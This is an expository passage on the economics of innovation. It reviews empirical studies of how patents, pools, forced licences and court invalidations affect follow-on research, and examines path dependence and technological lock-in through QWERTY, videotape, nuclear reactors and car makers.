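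The sewing machine patent pool may have done more harm than the lawsuits. Lampe and Moser (2010), in *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, found that patenting fell while the pool lasted, especially among its members, although in theory a pool should encourage new designs by lowering fees. Because firms may patent less without inventing less, Lampe and Moser also looked at how many stitches a minute the machines could sew. Speeds improved more slowly once the pool had formed, and faster progress resumed only after it had dissolved.

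In a second paper, *Patent Pools and Innovation in Substitute Technologies* (2013), Lampe and Moser found that other inventors had turned to the chain stitch, and that patents for chain-stitch machines rose substantially after 1856. A chain stitch is made from a single thread looped through itself, and it can unravel if the thread breaks. It was inferior for most purposes, but inventors who worked on it had less to fear from the pool. Anyone who improved the lockstitch would need the pool's licence and might have to face its members together in court. The pool had diverted invention towards the worse technology, whereas Watt's patent, if Selgin and Turner are right, diverted Trevithick towards the better one.

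The slowdown could have had other causes. The American Civil War and the start of a long depression in 1873 both fell within the pool's lifetime, and the recovery from that depression began soon after the pool ended. But a war or a slump should have discouraged work on both stitches, so neither easily explains why inventors moved from one to the other. Evidence from other industries also suggests that pools can slow innovation. Lampe and Moser later found a 16% fall in patenting after pools formed in twenty industries, according to Written Description (2012), a patent-law blog. Langlois argues that the Radio Corporation of America's pool, which licensed most of the important radio patents as a block, slowed innovation in radio.

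The charge against the pool therefore holds up fairly well. Its implications for patents in general are less clear, because without the pool the same firms would still have owned the same patents and might have kept suing one another. Lampe and Moser's results suggest that an agreement among patent owners can end a conflict and get products to buyers quickly, but leave both the owners and their rivals with less reason to improve those products.

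### The Wright patent

The Wright brothers applied for their main patent in March 1903, nine months before their first powered flight, and received it in 1906. It covered a way of balancing an aircraft by twisting its wings, so that one side gained lift as the other lost it, and using the rudder to correct the turn this caused. Glenn Curtiss and other builders got the same effect with ailerons, small movable surfaces attached to the wings. The Wrights sued Curtiss in 1909. An early court order against him lasted only a few months, but in 1913 a judge decided that ailerons infringed the patent, and in January 1914 an appeal court agreed.

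In the usual account, the dispute paralysed American aviation. The United States entered the First World War in April 1917 without a modern combat aircraft of its own, and its pilots flew French and British machines. Under pressure from the government, the manufacturers formed a patent pool in July 1917. Each paid $200 per aircraft, most of which went to the Wright company's successor and to Curtiss. Merges and Nelson cite the episode as an example of a broad patent that held back a cumulative technology until the government stepped in.

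Ron Katznelson and John Howells (2015), in *The Myth of the Early Aviation Patent Hold-Up*, argue that patents did not prevent American manufacturers from meeting the demand for aircraft. In their account, government officials promoted the story that patents had caused a deadlock because the government was by far the largest buyer and wanted to pay lower royalties. The government could threaten to take over the patents by law, so the owners accepted a pool that paid them less than they might otherwise have earned.

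Much of the record supports those who doubt that patents held back American aircraft. Curtiss kept building aircraft throughout the Wright lawsuits, developed the first successful flying boat in 1912, and sold many aircraft to Britain during the First World War. By 1917 his company was the largest aircraft manufacturer in the United States. American firms had few customers at home, partly because the federal government spent less than half a million dollars on military aviation between 1908 and 1913, while France and Germany each spent more than $20 million. Under a 1910 law, patent owners could claim compensation if the government used their inventions without a licence, but they could not stop it. The law protected the government's suppliers less clearly. After the 1917 patent pool removed the supposed obstacle, no American-designed fighter reached combat before the war ended sixteen months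 later. That is a short time to develop an aircraft, but it suggests that patents were not the only obstacle.

Katznelson and Howells probably go too far if they mean that the patent did no harm. In 1912 Wilbur Wright wrote sadly of what he and his brother might have achieved had they spent the time on experiments instead of lawsuits. Their company's aircraft fell behind its competitors'. The patent also threatened small manufacturers. In late 1916 the Wright company's successor asked for a royalty of 5%, with a minimum of $10,000 a year. A firm that sold ten aircraft at $8,000 each would have owed the minimum, an eighth of its revenue. Such terms could have kept small firms out of the business, including some with designs that nobody else was trying.

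The evidence that the Wright patent paralyzed American aviation is poor, and low demand for aircraft explains more of the country's lag than the patent does. The patent took up its owners' time and made aircraft more expensive to build, but Curtiss's record shows that a determined competitor could keep improving them.

### What a single case cannot show

Progress in British steam engineering after Watt's patent expired in 1800 is a poor guide to what would have happened between 1775 and 1800 without the patent, because other conditions had also changed. By 1812, steam engineers had better metalworking than in 1790 and received a monthly report on one another's engines. They would have progressed faster than their predecessors even if Watt had never had a patent.

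Comparisons between countries are also hard to interpret. European aviation advanced faster than American aviation, and the Wright patent was weaker in Europe, where German courts struck down much of it and the French case dragged on for years. But the French and German armies were spending heavily on aircraft, which could explain the faster progress.

It is also unclear what would have happened if Parliament had refused the extension in 1775. Hornblower might have been free to use the condenser from 1783 onward. Or Boulton might have withdrawn his money, leaving no good condenser for Hornblower to use. Boldrin and Levine have the first possibility in mind, and Bottomley the second. More documents could show how Boulton felt about the risk, but not what he would have done.

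The surviving documents are biased because many of them come from disputes about money. Cornish mine owners wanted to stop paying royalties and the American government wanted cheaper aircraft, so both had reason to exaggerate the harm that patents did. Watt and the Wrights had reason to deny it. These cases are also famous because people fought over them. Patents that owners licensed cheaply or rivals easily avoided leave few court records and rarely have books written about them, so famous cases make patents look more obstructive than they usually are. Famous cases also leave out inventions that people abandoned early for fear of a patent, because those leave no court records either.

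## What happens to research when patents are granted or removed?

Comparing patented inventions with unpatented ones is a misleading way to measure whether patents hold back later research, because people patent the inventions they expect to be valuable, and other researchers prefer to work on those too. Sampat and Williams (2019) found in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?* that patented human genes had looked more valuable than unpatented ones even before they were patented. The greater interest in those genes could therefore have hidden any reduction in research that the patents caused.

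Economists therefore look for cases in which something unrelated to an invention's value, such as the choice of judges, a war or an antitrust settlement, decided whether the patent owner could exclude others. They can use these cases to test the bargaining models described earlier, in which patents block improvements only when owners and improvers fail to agree on a licence.

### Patents that courts strike down

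In the United States, appeals in patent cases go to the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, where a computer randomly assigns three judges to each case. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, used this random assignment to measure the effects of removing a patent. One judge voted against the patent in 24% of cases and another in 76%. If three judges vote independently, a majority will reject a given patent about 22% of the time when each judge rejects 30% of patents, and about 65% of the time when each rejects 60%.

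Galasso and Schankerman estimated each panel's chance of invalidating a patent, using only the judges' votes in other cases, and found chances between 16% and 58%. Which panel an owner gets is unrelated to the value of the invention. If patents that went before panels more likely to invalidate them later attract more follow-on research, the likely reason is that more of those patents lost their protection.

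The sample contained 1,357 decisions from 1983 to 2008, and the court struck down at least part of the patent in 39% of them. In a plain comparison, the patents struck down received about as many later citations as those upheld. But owners probably fight harder for a patent when its technology is becoming more valuable, so the upheld patents would have attracted more research anyway. Using the lottery to correct for this, Galasso and Schankerman found that striking down a patent raised other inventors' citations to it by about 50% over five years. The average patent received about nine such citations in that time, so the gain amounts to a few extra inventions per patent. Their standard error implies a wide 95% range, from about 3% to 120%.

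American patent applicants must cite earlier inventions relevant to their own, and patent examiners add any that they missed. Because this duty continues after a court invalidates a patent, researchers can compare citations to the patent before and after the ruling. A citation indicates that a later inventor worked on something closely related, but it does not prove that the inventor used the earlier invention. Improvements that nobody patents produce no citations. Researchers also cannot tell from citation counts whether the patented improvements were important, whether they reached customers, or how much sooner they came.

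Publicity from the court cases probably does not explain the rise in citations. The rise began only two years after a ruling, when publicity would have faded, and the amount of press coverage made no difference. Invalidating patents more than fifteen years old, which had little time left to block anyone, had no clear effect. Galasso and Schankerman estimate that at most about a fifth of the rise came from inventors switching to the free technology from similar patented ones. They also checked the result against regulators' records in two fields. After courts invalidated a patent, requests for approval of related medical devices rose, but clinical trials of related drugs did not change measurably.

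The 50% average combines very different results across fields. In the main estimates, citations rose by 178% in computers and communications, 203% in electronics, and 320% in medical instruments and biotechnology. There was no statistically significant effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical inventions. A computer may contain hundreds of patented parts with many different owners, whereas a drug usually depends on only a few patents.

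These figures are less certain than the overall average. Galasso and Schankerman derived them from the complexity of each field's products and the concentration of its patents among a few owners. When they used only the electronics cases, the estimate was negative and far too imprecise to support a conclusion. The estimate for drugs was a rise of about 26%, but its margin of error runs from a fall of 20% to a near doubling, so the lack of a significant effect is weak evidence that there is no effect.

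The effect also depended on firm size. It came entirely from small firms citing large firms' patents, which made up about a fifth of the sample. When a large firm lost its patent, small firms' citations to that patent rose by about 520%. Most of the increase came from firms that had not cited the patent before, rather than from further inventions by firms that had. Small firms have few patents to trade for a licence. In other pairings of patent owner and citing firm, the two sides seem to have reached agreement more often or needed it less.

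Only about one in 2,000 of the patents that the United States granted in the 1980s and 1990s reached an appeal court in this kind of case, and those patents were more valuable than most. Gaessler, Harhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Patents, Freedom to Operate, and Follow-on Innovation*, studied a much broader set in Europe, where anyone may challenge a new patent at the European Patent Office within nine months of its grant. Gaessler, Harhoff and Sorg explain in an earlier version, *Bargaining Failure and Freedom to Operate*, that staff shortages at the office affected the outcome of these challenges for reasons unrelated to the invention. The shortages therefore served the same purpose in their study as the random assignment of judges did in the study of court cases.

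One study found that invalidating a patent raised citations to it by 16% on average. The effect was largest for patents of low or high value. For a minor invention, a licence may not be worth the cost of negotiating it. The owner of a major one may not want to license a competitor at any price the competitor could pay, as Boulton and Watt did not want to license Hornblower. Better procedures for agreeing on licences might solve the problem for minor inventions, but they would do little about owners who don't want to license major ones.

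All this research starts from inventions that already exist. When a court strikes down one patent, inventors elsewhere can still hope to profit from theirs. Galasso and Schankerman therefore warn against concluding that society would gain by abolishing patents in the fields where they found that patents block later research.

### Two kinds of rights over human genes

The Human Genome Project, a public effort to sequence human DNA in full, began in 1990, and from 1996 its laboratories posted their results online within a day. Celera, a private company, began a rival effort in 1999 and released a draft in 2001. Academic researchers could use Celera's data without charge for non-commercial work. But Celera restricted copying and sold access to larger institutions, and anyone who wanted to develop a product had to negotiate a licence. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15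 million a year. Celera's contracts protected a gene only until the public project had sequenced it too, and by 2003 the public project had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft.

Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, identified 1,682 genes that Celera held in this way and followed them until 2009. On average, scientists published 1.2 papers linking each gene to a human trait or disease, compared with 2.1 for other genes first sequenced in the same year. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests for about 3% of Celera's genes and 5.4% of the others. These gaps arose partly because the public project had deliberately sequenced medically important genes first. After allowing for such differences, Williams estimated that Celera's rights reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%.

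Williams's most convincing comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier scientific interest in a gene did not predict which group it fell into. Publications on the second group soon caught up with those on the first, but knowledge of what the genes did continued to lag. Williams could not rule out that each extra year under Celera's control had left research exactly one year behind, permanently, which would be a one-off delay rather than a lower rate of progress.

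Celera may also have sped up the sequencing itself, which would offset at least part of the delay. A few months after the company announced its plans in 1998, the public project brought forward its completion date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credited the competition. If they were right, Celera may have given researchers access to most genes up to two years early while holding back a small minority for a year or two. Williams's results show that the restrictions did harm once the data existed, but the company's entry could still have been a net benefit.

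Sampat and Williams then looked at ordinary gene patents and reached a different result. They matched the gene sequences in patent applications with records of later scientific work and commercial investment. One method compared genes in successful applications with genes in unsuccessful ones. The other relied on the fact that some examiners grant patents more readily than others, so similar applications can have different outcomes. They found with both methods that gene patents had, on average, no important effect on follow-on innovation.

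The two results are compatible because the rights worked differently. Celera's conditions applied to the data, so a company had to accept them before it could begin. A patent application discloses the sequence to everyone, so a researcher can often start work and deal with the patent only if the owner objects. Patent owners seldom sued academic scientists. Williams also cites research by Fiona Murray and colleagues on genetically engineered mice that DuPont controlled. As with Celera's data, scientists needed access to the mice and could not easily replace them. Murray and her colleagues found that removing restrictions on the mice raised citations to related papers by 20% to 40%.

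This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. Even if the average effect is near zero, a few patents could have done serious damage. Myriad Genetics used its patents on two genes linked to breast cancer to stop other laboratories from selling tests for those genes, until the US Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that nobody could patent naturally occurring DNA.

### Forced licences

In 1956 the Bell System, which ran most of the American telephone network, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents without royalties. The settlement covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired American patents. More than half were mainly used outside telecommunications, because the company's research arm, Bell Labs, worked on a wide range of subjects, from chemistry to transistors. The government failed to break Bell up, so the licences were nearly the only change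 for other firms.

In *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017) found that other companies' citations to these patents rose by 17%, or about 1,000 citations, in the first five years. Citations rose by 32% among start-ups and individual inventors and by about 6% among large, old firms. This fits the American court cases, in which small firms also gained most. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, thought the case against Bell was one of the most important events for the commercial semiconductor industry.

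In telecommunications equipment, which the government had hoped to open to competition, citations did not rise. Bell's local telephone companies bought their equipment from Bell's own factory and refused to connect telephones made by anyone else. Competitors could now use Bell's inventions for free but still had hardly any customers. The published version of the study, by Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020), compares Bell's patents with closely matched patents from other firms and again finds a lasting increase only outside telecommunications. Removing an incumbent's patents may achieve nothing while another friction still protects it.

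Bell built on its own patents less after 1956, but the fall was too small to cancel the gains elsewhere. This is only weak evidence that forced licensing does little harm to inventors' incentives, because regulators set Bell's prices to give it a steady return on its investment, and a company without this protection might have cut its research. The settlement also kept Bell out of other industries, and its laboratories turned more towards telecommunications.

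During the First World War the United States seized the American patents of German chemical companies, and later licensed many of them to American firms. Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, used nearly 130,000 inventions to compare narrow areas of chemistry where these patents were licensed with areas where they were not. They found that the licences increased American invention by 20%, although the gain took several years to appear. One likely reason is that a patent rarely contains everything a manufacturer needs to know, so American firms had to learn how to make German dyes and drugs by trial and error.

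The former owners apparently did not give up research. Baten, Bianchi and Moser examined German patents and found that invention in Germany was 28% higher in the fields where the Americans had forced licences. Perhaps the new competition pushed German firms to keep ahead. But they also had reason to see the seizure as a consequence of losing a war. If governments regularly forced such licences in peacetime, firms would expect it and might invest less from the start.

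### Publishing patents sooner

Bessen and Maskin doubted that published patents teach other inventors much. A change in American law made it possible to test this. Until 2000, the United States kept an application secret until it granted the patent, which often took years. Since late November of that year, it has published most new applications after eighteen months, as Europe already did. In *Patent Publication and Innovation*, Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023) compared American patents with European patents on the same inventions, since the European rules had not changed.

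Under the new law, most patents were published about two years earlier. American patents then received more citations, and sooner. Very similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that firms were wasting less effort on things others had already invented. Companies in fields where the patent office had been slowest had the most to learn from early publication, and they increased their research spending relative to others. Disclosure seems to speed up later invention, and the benefit depends on how promptly it happens. A patent system can therefore inform some improvers while blocking others, but studies of invalidated patents don't measure the benefit of disclosure because those patents were already public.

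### Patents within standards

Mark Lemley and Carl Shapiro argued in *Patent Holdup and Royalty Stacking* (2007) that hold-up and royalty stacking are most dangerous for complex products such as telephones, which contain many patented parts.

In *An Empirical Examination of Patent Holdup*, Galetovic, Haber and Levine (2015) used prices to test whether hold-up was a serious problem. They reasoned that if it were, quality-adjusted prices would fall slowly for products that depend on standard-essential patents. They found that these prices had fallen faster than those of any other products in the American economy. Progress in these industries also did not accelerate after 2006, when the Supreme Court made it harder to get court orders against infringers. Haber also co-edited *The Battle Over Patents*, a collection from a project that Qualcomm helped to fund.

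The evidence counts strongly against the idea that hold-up has brought these industries to a standstill, but it is less informative about smaller costs. Suppose the price of a device of given quality falls from 100 to 80 in a year. If patent owners add 10% to the price in both years, it falls from 110 to 88, also a 20% fall. Buyers pay more, but the rate of decline is the same. Prices might also have fallen faster if more firms had been able to enter. The test based on the 2006 ruling is better in this respect, although the ruling removed only part of the patent owners' bargaining power.

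Royalty stacking did serious damage to at least one standard. HEVC, a video format completed in 2013, needs about half as much data as its predecessor for the same picture quality. Most manufacturers could license nearly all the patents they needed for the predecessor from one pool. HEVC had two pools by 2015 and three by 2017, and some patent owners joined none of them. The second pool wanted a share of the revenue from streamed video as well as a fee on each device. Cisco, which makes networking and video equipment, complained in 2015 that licences from the first two pools could cost up to sixteen times as much per unit as those for the predecessor.

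In September 2015, Cisco joined Amazon, Google, Intel, Microsoft, Mozilla and Netflix in an alliance to develop a format that anyone could use without paying. They released it as AV1 in 2018. In the month of its release, the second HEVC pool dropped its fees on streamed video. Despite the licensing problems, Apple had adopted HEVC in 2017, and makers of high-resolution televisions used it too. But it spread slowly on the web, and Google's Chrome browser did not support it until 2022. The dispute delayed HEVC, led companies to fund the development of AV1, and forced device makers to support both. Since 2020, however, the licensing company Sisvel has offered a paid licence for patents that it considers essential to AV1.

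### Which inventions people choose to work on

AV1 is an example of how patents can change the direction of research. Petra Moser found a broader example in the catalogues of two world's fairs, held in London in 1851 and Philadelphia in 1876 (*How Do Patent Laws Influence Innovation?*, 2005). The catalogues describe almost 15,000 inventions, patented or not. Countries without patent laws, such as Switzerland, still produced many good inventions, but their inventors concentrated on a few industries where they could protect their work by secrecy, such as scientific instruments and food processing.

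The Netherlands abolished patents in 1869, and food processing grew from 11% of Dutch exhibits at the first fair to 37% at the second. The Dutch shift could have had other causes, but the pattern is the same across countries. Abolishing patents would therefore probably move research towards things that are easy to keep secret, which would also leave later inventors less to learn from.

The length of a patent matters too, because clinical trials use up part of it. A drug whose trials take five years may have fifteen years of protected sales, while one whose trials take fifteen years has only about five. In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Budish, Roin and Williams looked for the effect of this difference on cancer research. A trial in patients with advanced cancer can show quickly whether a drug prolongs their lives, but a trial for early cancer or prevention may take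 a decade or more.

Companies ran far more trials for the patients with the shortest life expectancy. This may be because advanced cases are more urgent, so Budish, Roin and Williams also looked at leukaemia and other blood cancers, where regulators accept changes in the blood as early evidence that a drug works. In those cancers, the bias against patients with longer to live disappeared. It was also weaker in trials with public funding. They estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the missing research. Some of that loss may be due to companies' general impatience rather than to patent law, and the study cannot fully separate the two. Where the patent term is the cause, useful treatments come late because their protection is too short, which is the opposite of what happened with Celera's genes.

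### How the effects differ by field

Three of the estimates cover broad groups of patents and are close together: 16% for the European challenges, 17% for Bell and 20% for the German chemical patents. The estimate from American appeals is higher, at 50%, probably because people fight hardest over patents that block something valuable, but its margin of error includes the other three. None of these percentages measures the speed of technical progress. If 16% more inventors work on a problem, some will find the same thing, so the technology is likely to improve by less than 16%.

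In chemicals, the wartime German licences increased invention, while the American court decisions had no clear effect. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the court estimate is imprecise enough to allow a rise of 20%. The circumstances also differed, since the licences released whole groups of patents at once, to firms in a country that was trying to catch up.

| Field | What changed | Effect on later research |
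|---|---|---|
| Computers and communications | US court struck down a patent | Citations up 178% (Galasso and Schankerman) |
| Electronics | US court struck down a patent | Citations up 203%, but not confirmed by electronics cases alone (Galasso and Schankerman) |
| Medical instruments and biotechnology | US court struck down a patent | Citations up 320% (Galasso and Schankerman) |
| Drugs, chemicals, mechanical inventions | US court struck down a patent | No clear effect, with wide margins of error (Galasso and Schankerman) |
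| All fields, Europe | Patent office revoked a patent after a challenge | Citations up 16% (Gaessler and colleagues) |
| Human genes | Celera restricted use of its data by contract | Research and products down 20–30% (Williams) |
| Human genes | Patent office granted a patent | No important effect on average (Sampat and Williams) |
| Chemicals, after the First World War | US licensed seized German patents | American invention up 20% (Moser and Voena) |
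| All Bell patents | Bell licensed them without royalties | Citations up 17% (Watzinger and colleagues) |
| Telecommunications equipment | Bell licensed its patents without royalties | No increase (Watzinger and colleagues) |

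## Can an industry get stuck with an inferior technology?

A technology that nobody owns may obstruct a better one just because more people already use it, and may do so long after a patent would have expired. In the 1980s several economists argued that a market can settle on the worse of two technologies by accident and then stay with it. Their critics replied that nobody had found a convincing case of this happening.

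### How an early lead becomes permanent

The economist Brian Arthur developed the best-known model of this process in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its standard version in 1989. Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. Buyers arrive one at a time in random order, as their old machines wear out, and each must choose A or B and keep it. Half naturally prefer A and half prefer B. Each purchase makes the chosen technology more valuable to later buyers, for instance because its makers learn from experience.

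Puffert, an economic historian who has studied railway gauges, reproduces Arthur's numbers in a survey of path dependence. At the start, a buyer who prefers A gets 10 from A and 8 from B, and a buyer who prefers B gets the reverse. Each purchase of a technology adds 0.1 to its value for later buyers. At first all buyers follow their own taste, so the gap in buyers between A and B rises and falls at random. Once A is more than 20 buyers ahead, its lead adds more than 2 to its relative value, which outweighs the preference for B, so everyone buys A from then on.

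With these numbers, one technology always wins eventually, after somewhat more than 400 purchases on average. A technology that gets 10 buyers ahead has about a three-in-four chance of winning. If purchases did not raise a technology's value, the random order in which buyers arrive would average out and each technology would end up with half the market.

Neither outcome is worse in this version, since half the buyers would have preferred one and half the other. Arthur's second example, in which all buyers are alike, does produce a loss. A is worth 10 to the first buyer and its value rises by 0.1 with each purchase, while B starts at 4 and rises by 0.3. The first buyer chooses A, which makes A still more attractive to the next, and nobody ever buys B. A hundred buyers of A receive 1,495 in total. If all of them had chosen B, they would have received 1,885, but the early buyers would have had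 to accept less so that later ones could receive more.

Liebowitz and Margolis objected in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that a gap like this is an opportunity for profit. A firm that owned B could pay the first 20 buyers a total of about 63 to choose it. B would then be the better choice for the remaining buyers, and the firm could charge them up to 948 for the difference. Arthur had assumed that both technologies were open to everyone, so nobody could recover the 63, because rivals would sell B to the later buyers without the extra charge. In this example, a patent on B would keep those rivals out and make it profitable for the owner to get the better technology adopted.

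The firm would also have to know in advance that B would improve three times as fast as A. Puffert points out that people in the historical cases usually didn't know such things, and not knowing can stop the owner of a promising technology as easily as it can stop the buyers.

### When everyone waits for everyone else

In Arthur's model, buyers must buy something and do not care what later buyers choose. In *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985), Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner instead studied an industry that already shares one standard and must decide whether to move to a better one.

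The earlier example of the messaging app left out the cost of moving. Suppose 100 users each gain 0.1 from every fellow user on the same standard, so each now gets 9.9. A new standard would give each of them an extra 3 and would cost 2 to adopt. A user who moves alone gets only 1, but if all of them move, each gets 10.9. Moving is worthwhile only for someone who expects at least 45 others to move. If nobody expects that, all 100 stay and each forgoes a gain of 1.

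Now suppose the new standard costs 4 to adopt. If all users switch together, each gets 8.9, which is less than the 9.9 they already have, so they are right to stay. In both cases, an observer would see a better standard on sale and nobody using it. Telling harmful lock-in from sensible inertia requires knowing the cost of switching, which engineers often leave out when they compare two designs.

Farrell and Saloner showed that users need not be trapped when a change is worthwhile. If the 100 users decide in turn, and all of them know that everyone would gain from switching, the last user will follow the other 99 rather than be left alone. The 99th user can foresee this and will switch too, and so on back to the first. The result changes when users are unsure how much the others want the new standard. Very keen users switch at once and may start a bandwagon, but moderately keen users wait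 to see whether anyone else goes first. If everyone is moderately keen, nobody switches. This can cause excess inertia, but users who all want the same thing can often overcome it by talking to one another.

### The QWERTY keyboard

The most famous supposed case of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In his 1985 article *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David argued that the layout won by an accident of timing. Its designers in the 1870s had arranged the letters partly to keep an early machine from jamming, a problem that later machines did not have. But typing schools and manuals first taught touch typing on QWERTY. Offices bought QWERTY machines because they could hire typists trained on them, which gave more people a reason to learn the layout.

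David named three conditions that made the choice last: typists' skills had to match their machines, each became more useful as the other spread, and a skill, once learned, was expensive to replace. In the 1930s August Dvorak patented a layout meant to be faster, but almost nobody switched to it. David cited US Navy experiments in which the cost of retraining typists on Dvorak's layout was recovered within ten days of full-time work.

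*The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) disputes this account. Lewin (2001) summarizes its findings in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY*. Dvorak's own comparisons had no control groups and used students of different ages and abilities. The Navy's 1944 study also had serious flaws, and Dvorak may have helped run it. He owned the patent on his keyboard and was then the Navy's leading expert on time-and-motion studies. In 1956, a more careful test by Earle Strong for the US government found that retraining typists on Dvorak was no better than giving them more training on QWERTY. David had not mentioned this test, which Liebowitz and Margolis considered imperfect. Later ergonomic studies estimated Dvorak's advantage at between zero and about 6%.

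A small advantage might still be worth having. If retraining takes 100 hours and makes a typist 4% faster, someone who types for 40 hours a week gets the time back in a little over a year, while someone who types for five hours a week needs nearly ten years. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey therefore asked why an insurance company with 3,000 typists had never changed its keyboards. David answered, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999), that this tests only whether switching is profitable for one firm in the situation it has inherited, and cannot show which keyboard would have been best from the start.

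David is right about that, but McCloskey's question is still a good one. A company that large can buy whatever machines it likes and train its own staff, so it depends much less on what everybody else does, although new recruits would still arrive knowing QWERTY. Finding a Dvorak machine is no longer difficult, because most computers now let their owners switch to Dvorak in the settings. Few people do, most likely because the gain is small.

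The critics' case against David's explanation of how QWERTY won is weaker. Puffert notes that they never addressed David's point about typing schools. They suggested that manufacturers could have offered training on other keyboards, but gave no evidence that any did so when touch typing was new. QWERTY is therefore still a reasonable example of path dependence, even if it is a poor example of an inferior technology.

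Videotape is a similar case. Sony's Betamax went on sale in 1975, a year before VHS, and lost. Owners wanted to exchange tapes and rent films, so both formats had strong network effects. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online explainer, cites VHS as an example of a market locked into the worse technology. Liebowitz and Margolis deny that it was worse. The first Betamax cassettes recorded for one hour and the first VHS cassettes for two, long enough for most films. The longer recording time gave buyers a practical reason to prefer VHS, and network effects probably then turned its lead into a monopoly.

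### Was the mistake avoidable?

Liebowitz and Margolis thought economists had used the plausibility of harmless path dependence to make a much stronger claim look plausible, so they divided path dependence into three degrees. In the first, early events decide the outcome, but it is as good as any other. In the second, the outcome is worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known this when the choice was made. In the third, people could have known of a better alternative, and adopting it would have cost less than it was worth, but they did not adopt it. Only the third, a "remediable" error, means the market failed. In *Path Dependence* (1998), they wrote that claims of third-degree path dependence had no empirical support in private markets.

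This test includes the cost of organising a change. The 100 users in the earlier example would gain 100 in total by moving to the cheaper standard. If organising the move cost 150, Liebowitz and Margolis would call staying efficient, because organisers' time is as real a cost as materials. If it cost 50, staying would be a remediable error.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’* (2000), David objected that the definition settles the question in advance. Rational people who knew of a cheap escape would already have taken it, he argued, so lasting examples were bound to be as scarce as "hens' teeth". The cost of escaping or repairing a bad choice is also part of the harm it did. Programmers had once saved memory by storing years as two digits, and David put the cost of repairing their software before the year 2000 at about $300 billion. The repairs were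 sensible by 1999, so someone assessing only that year's decisions would have found no mistake.

He also disputed the burden of proof. When a product gains value from having more users, standard theory no longer implies that competition will select the best one, so he argued that anyone who thinks it did should supply the evidence. But this gap in the theory does not show that the outcome was bad, and a claim that an industry adopted an inferior technology still requires evidence about the alternatives.

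Liebowitz and Margolis defined the degrees of path dependence to help decide whether markets fail and whether a government should step in. The degrees matter less for the speed of technological change, because a poor design holds an industry back just as much when nobody could have known it was inferior. The cases they set aside as unforeseeable could therefore be among the most damaging.

### Reactors designed for submarines

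David considered the keyboard a minor illustration and thought nuclear power was a better case. Most of the world's reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water both to carry heat away and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Britain and France first built reactors that used graphite and gas instead, and Canada used heavy water. These designs can run on natural uranium, whereas light-water reactors need enriched fuel. Later gas-cooled reactors turn more of their heat into electricity than light-water reactors do.

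*Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan 1990) traces the dominance of light water reactors largely to the US Navy, which adopted them early for submarines and spent heavily on developing them. Power stations on land do not need the compact reactors that submarines do, but by the time electricity companies wanted reactors, light water had a large head start and its rivals could not catch up. The Navy's choice was deliberate and sensible, and was an accident only in the sense that it was not made with power stations in mind.

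The effect has lasted. According to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), pressurised-water reactors, the type the Navy developed, became the leading design in the 1970s and are still growing in number, while boiling-water and heavy-water reactors have declined in recent years.

Cowan reports that light-water reactors are considered inferior to other technologies, but this is hard to establish because no rival has had comparable investment and experience. Britain's record with gas-cooled reactors is discouraging. It persisted with them long after most countries had changed to light water, and Dungeness B, the first advanced gas-cooled station it ordered, took about seventeen years to produce any electricity. Bad management explains some of that delay, and a country working almost alone on a design learns slowly. There is good evidence that a military purchase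 decided which reactor the world developed, but much weaker evidence that nuclear power would otherwise have been cheaper.

### Car makers and their past research

A single case always leaves doubt about what would have happened with the other technology. In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (2016), Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues studied many car makers over several decades, using patents from 80 countries. They classed patents on the internal combustion engine as "dirty" and those on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as "clean". Firms depended on different national markets and so faced different fuel prices.

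Firms patented more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones where fuel was more expensive. But they also tended to continue the kind of research they had done before, such as work on engines, and the work of other inventors around them had a similar influence.

A firm can get stuck with an inferior technology on its own, without any standard or network effect. Suppose a firm has 90 engine patents and 10 battery patents, and its engineers' output in each field is proportional to what the firm already knows there. An engineer then produces nine times as many inventions in engines as he would in batteries. Moving him to batteries is profitable only if a battery invention is worth more than nine times as much as an engine invention, even if batteries have the better future. Each year he stays with engines, the gap between the firm's knowledge of the two fields widens.

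This patent evidence is better evidence of diverted progress than the keyboard or videotape cases, though it doesn't measure how good the neglected inventions would have been. The industry may also be less stuck than its older firms. Tesla had never made a petrol engine, and BYD made batteries before it made cars. Newcomers with different experience can pursue research that established firms neglect, if they can raise the money and enter the market.

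### Getting out

Lock-in ends when somebody changes the payoffs that keep each user in place. One way is to build a converter, so that those who move can still deal with those who stay. In the example of the 100 users, a converter that preserved half the value of contact between the two standards would only reduce the number of others each user must expect to move from 45 to 40. But a converter that preserved 90% of the value would let the first user gain by moving alone, receiving a value of 9.91 instead of 9.9.

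A converter can also keep an old system going. Thomas Edison's early power stations supplied direct current, which was impractical to send over long distances at the time. David recounts that Edison had not expected anyone to find an economical way to link these systems to alternating-current networks. Once engineers found one, a city could bring in power from a distant alternating-current station without replacing its customers' motors. This made alternating current easier to adopt, but it also made removing the direct-current systems less urgent.

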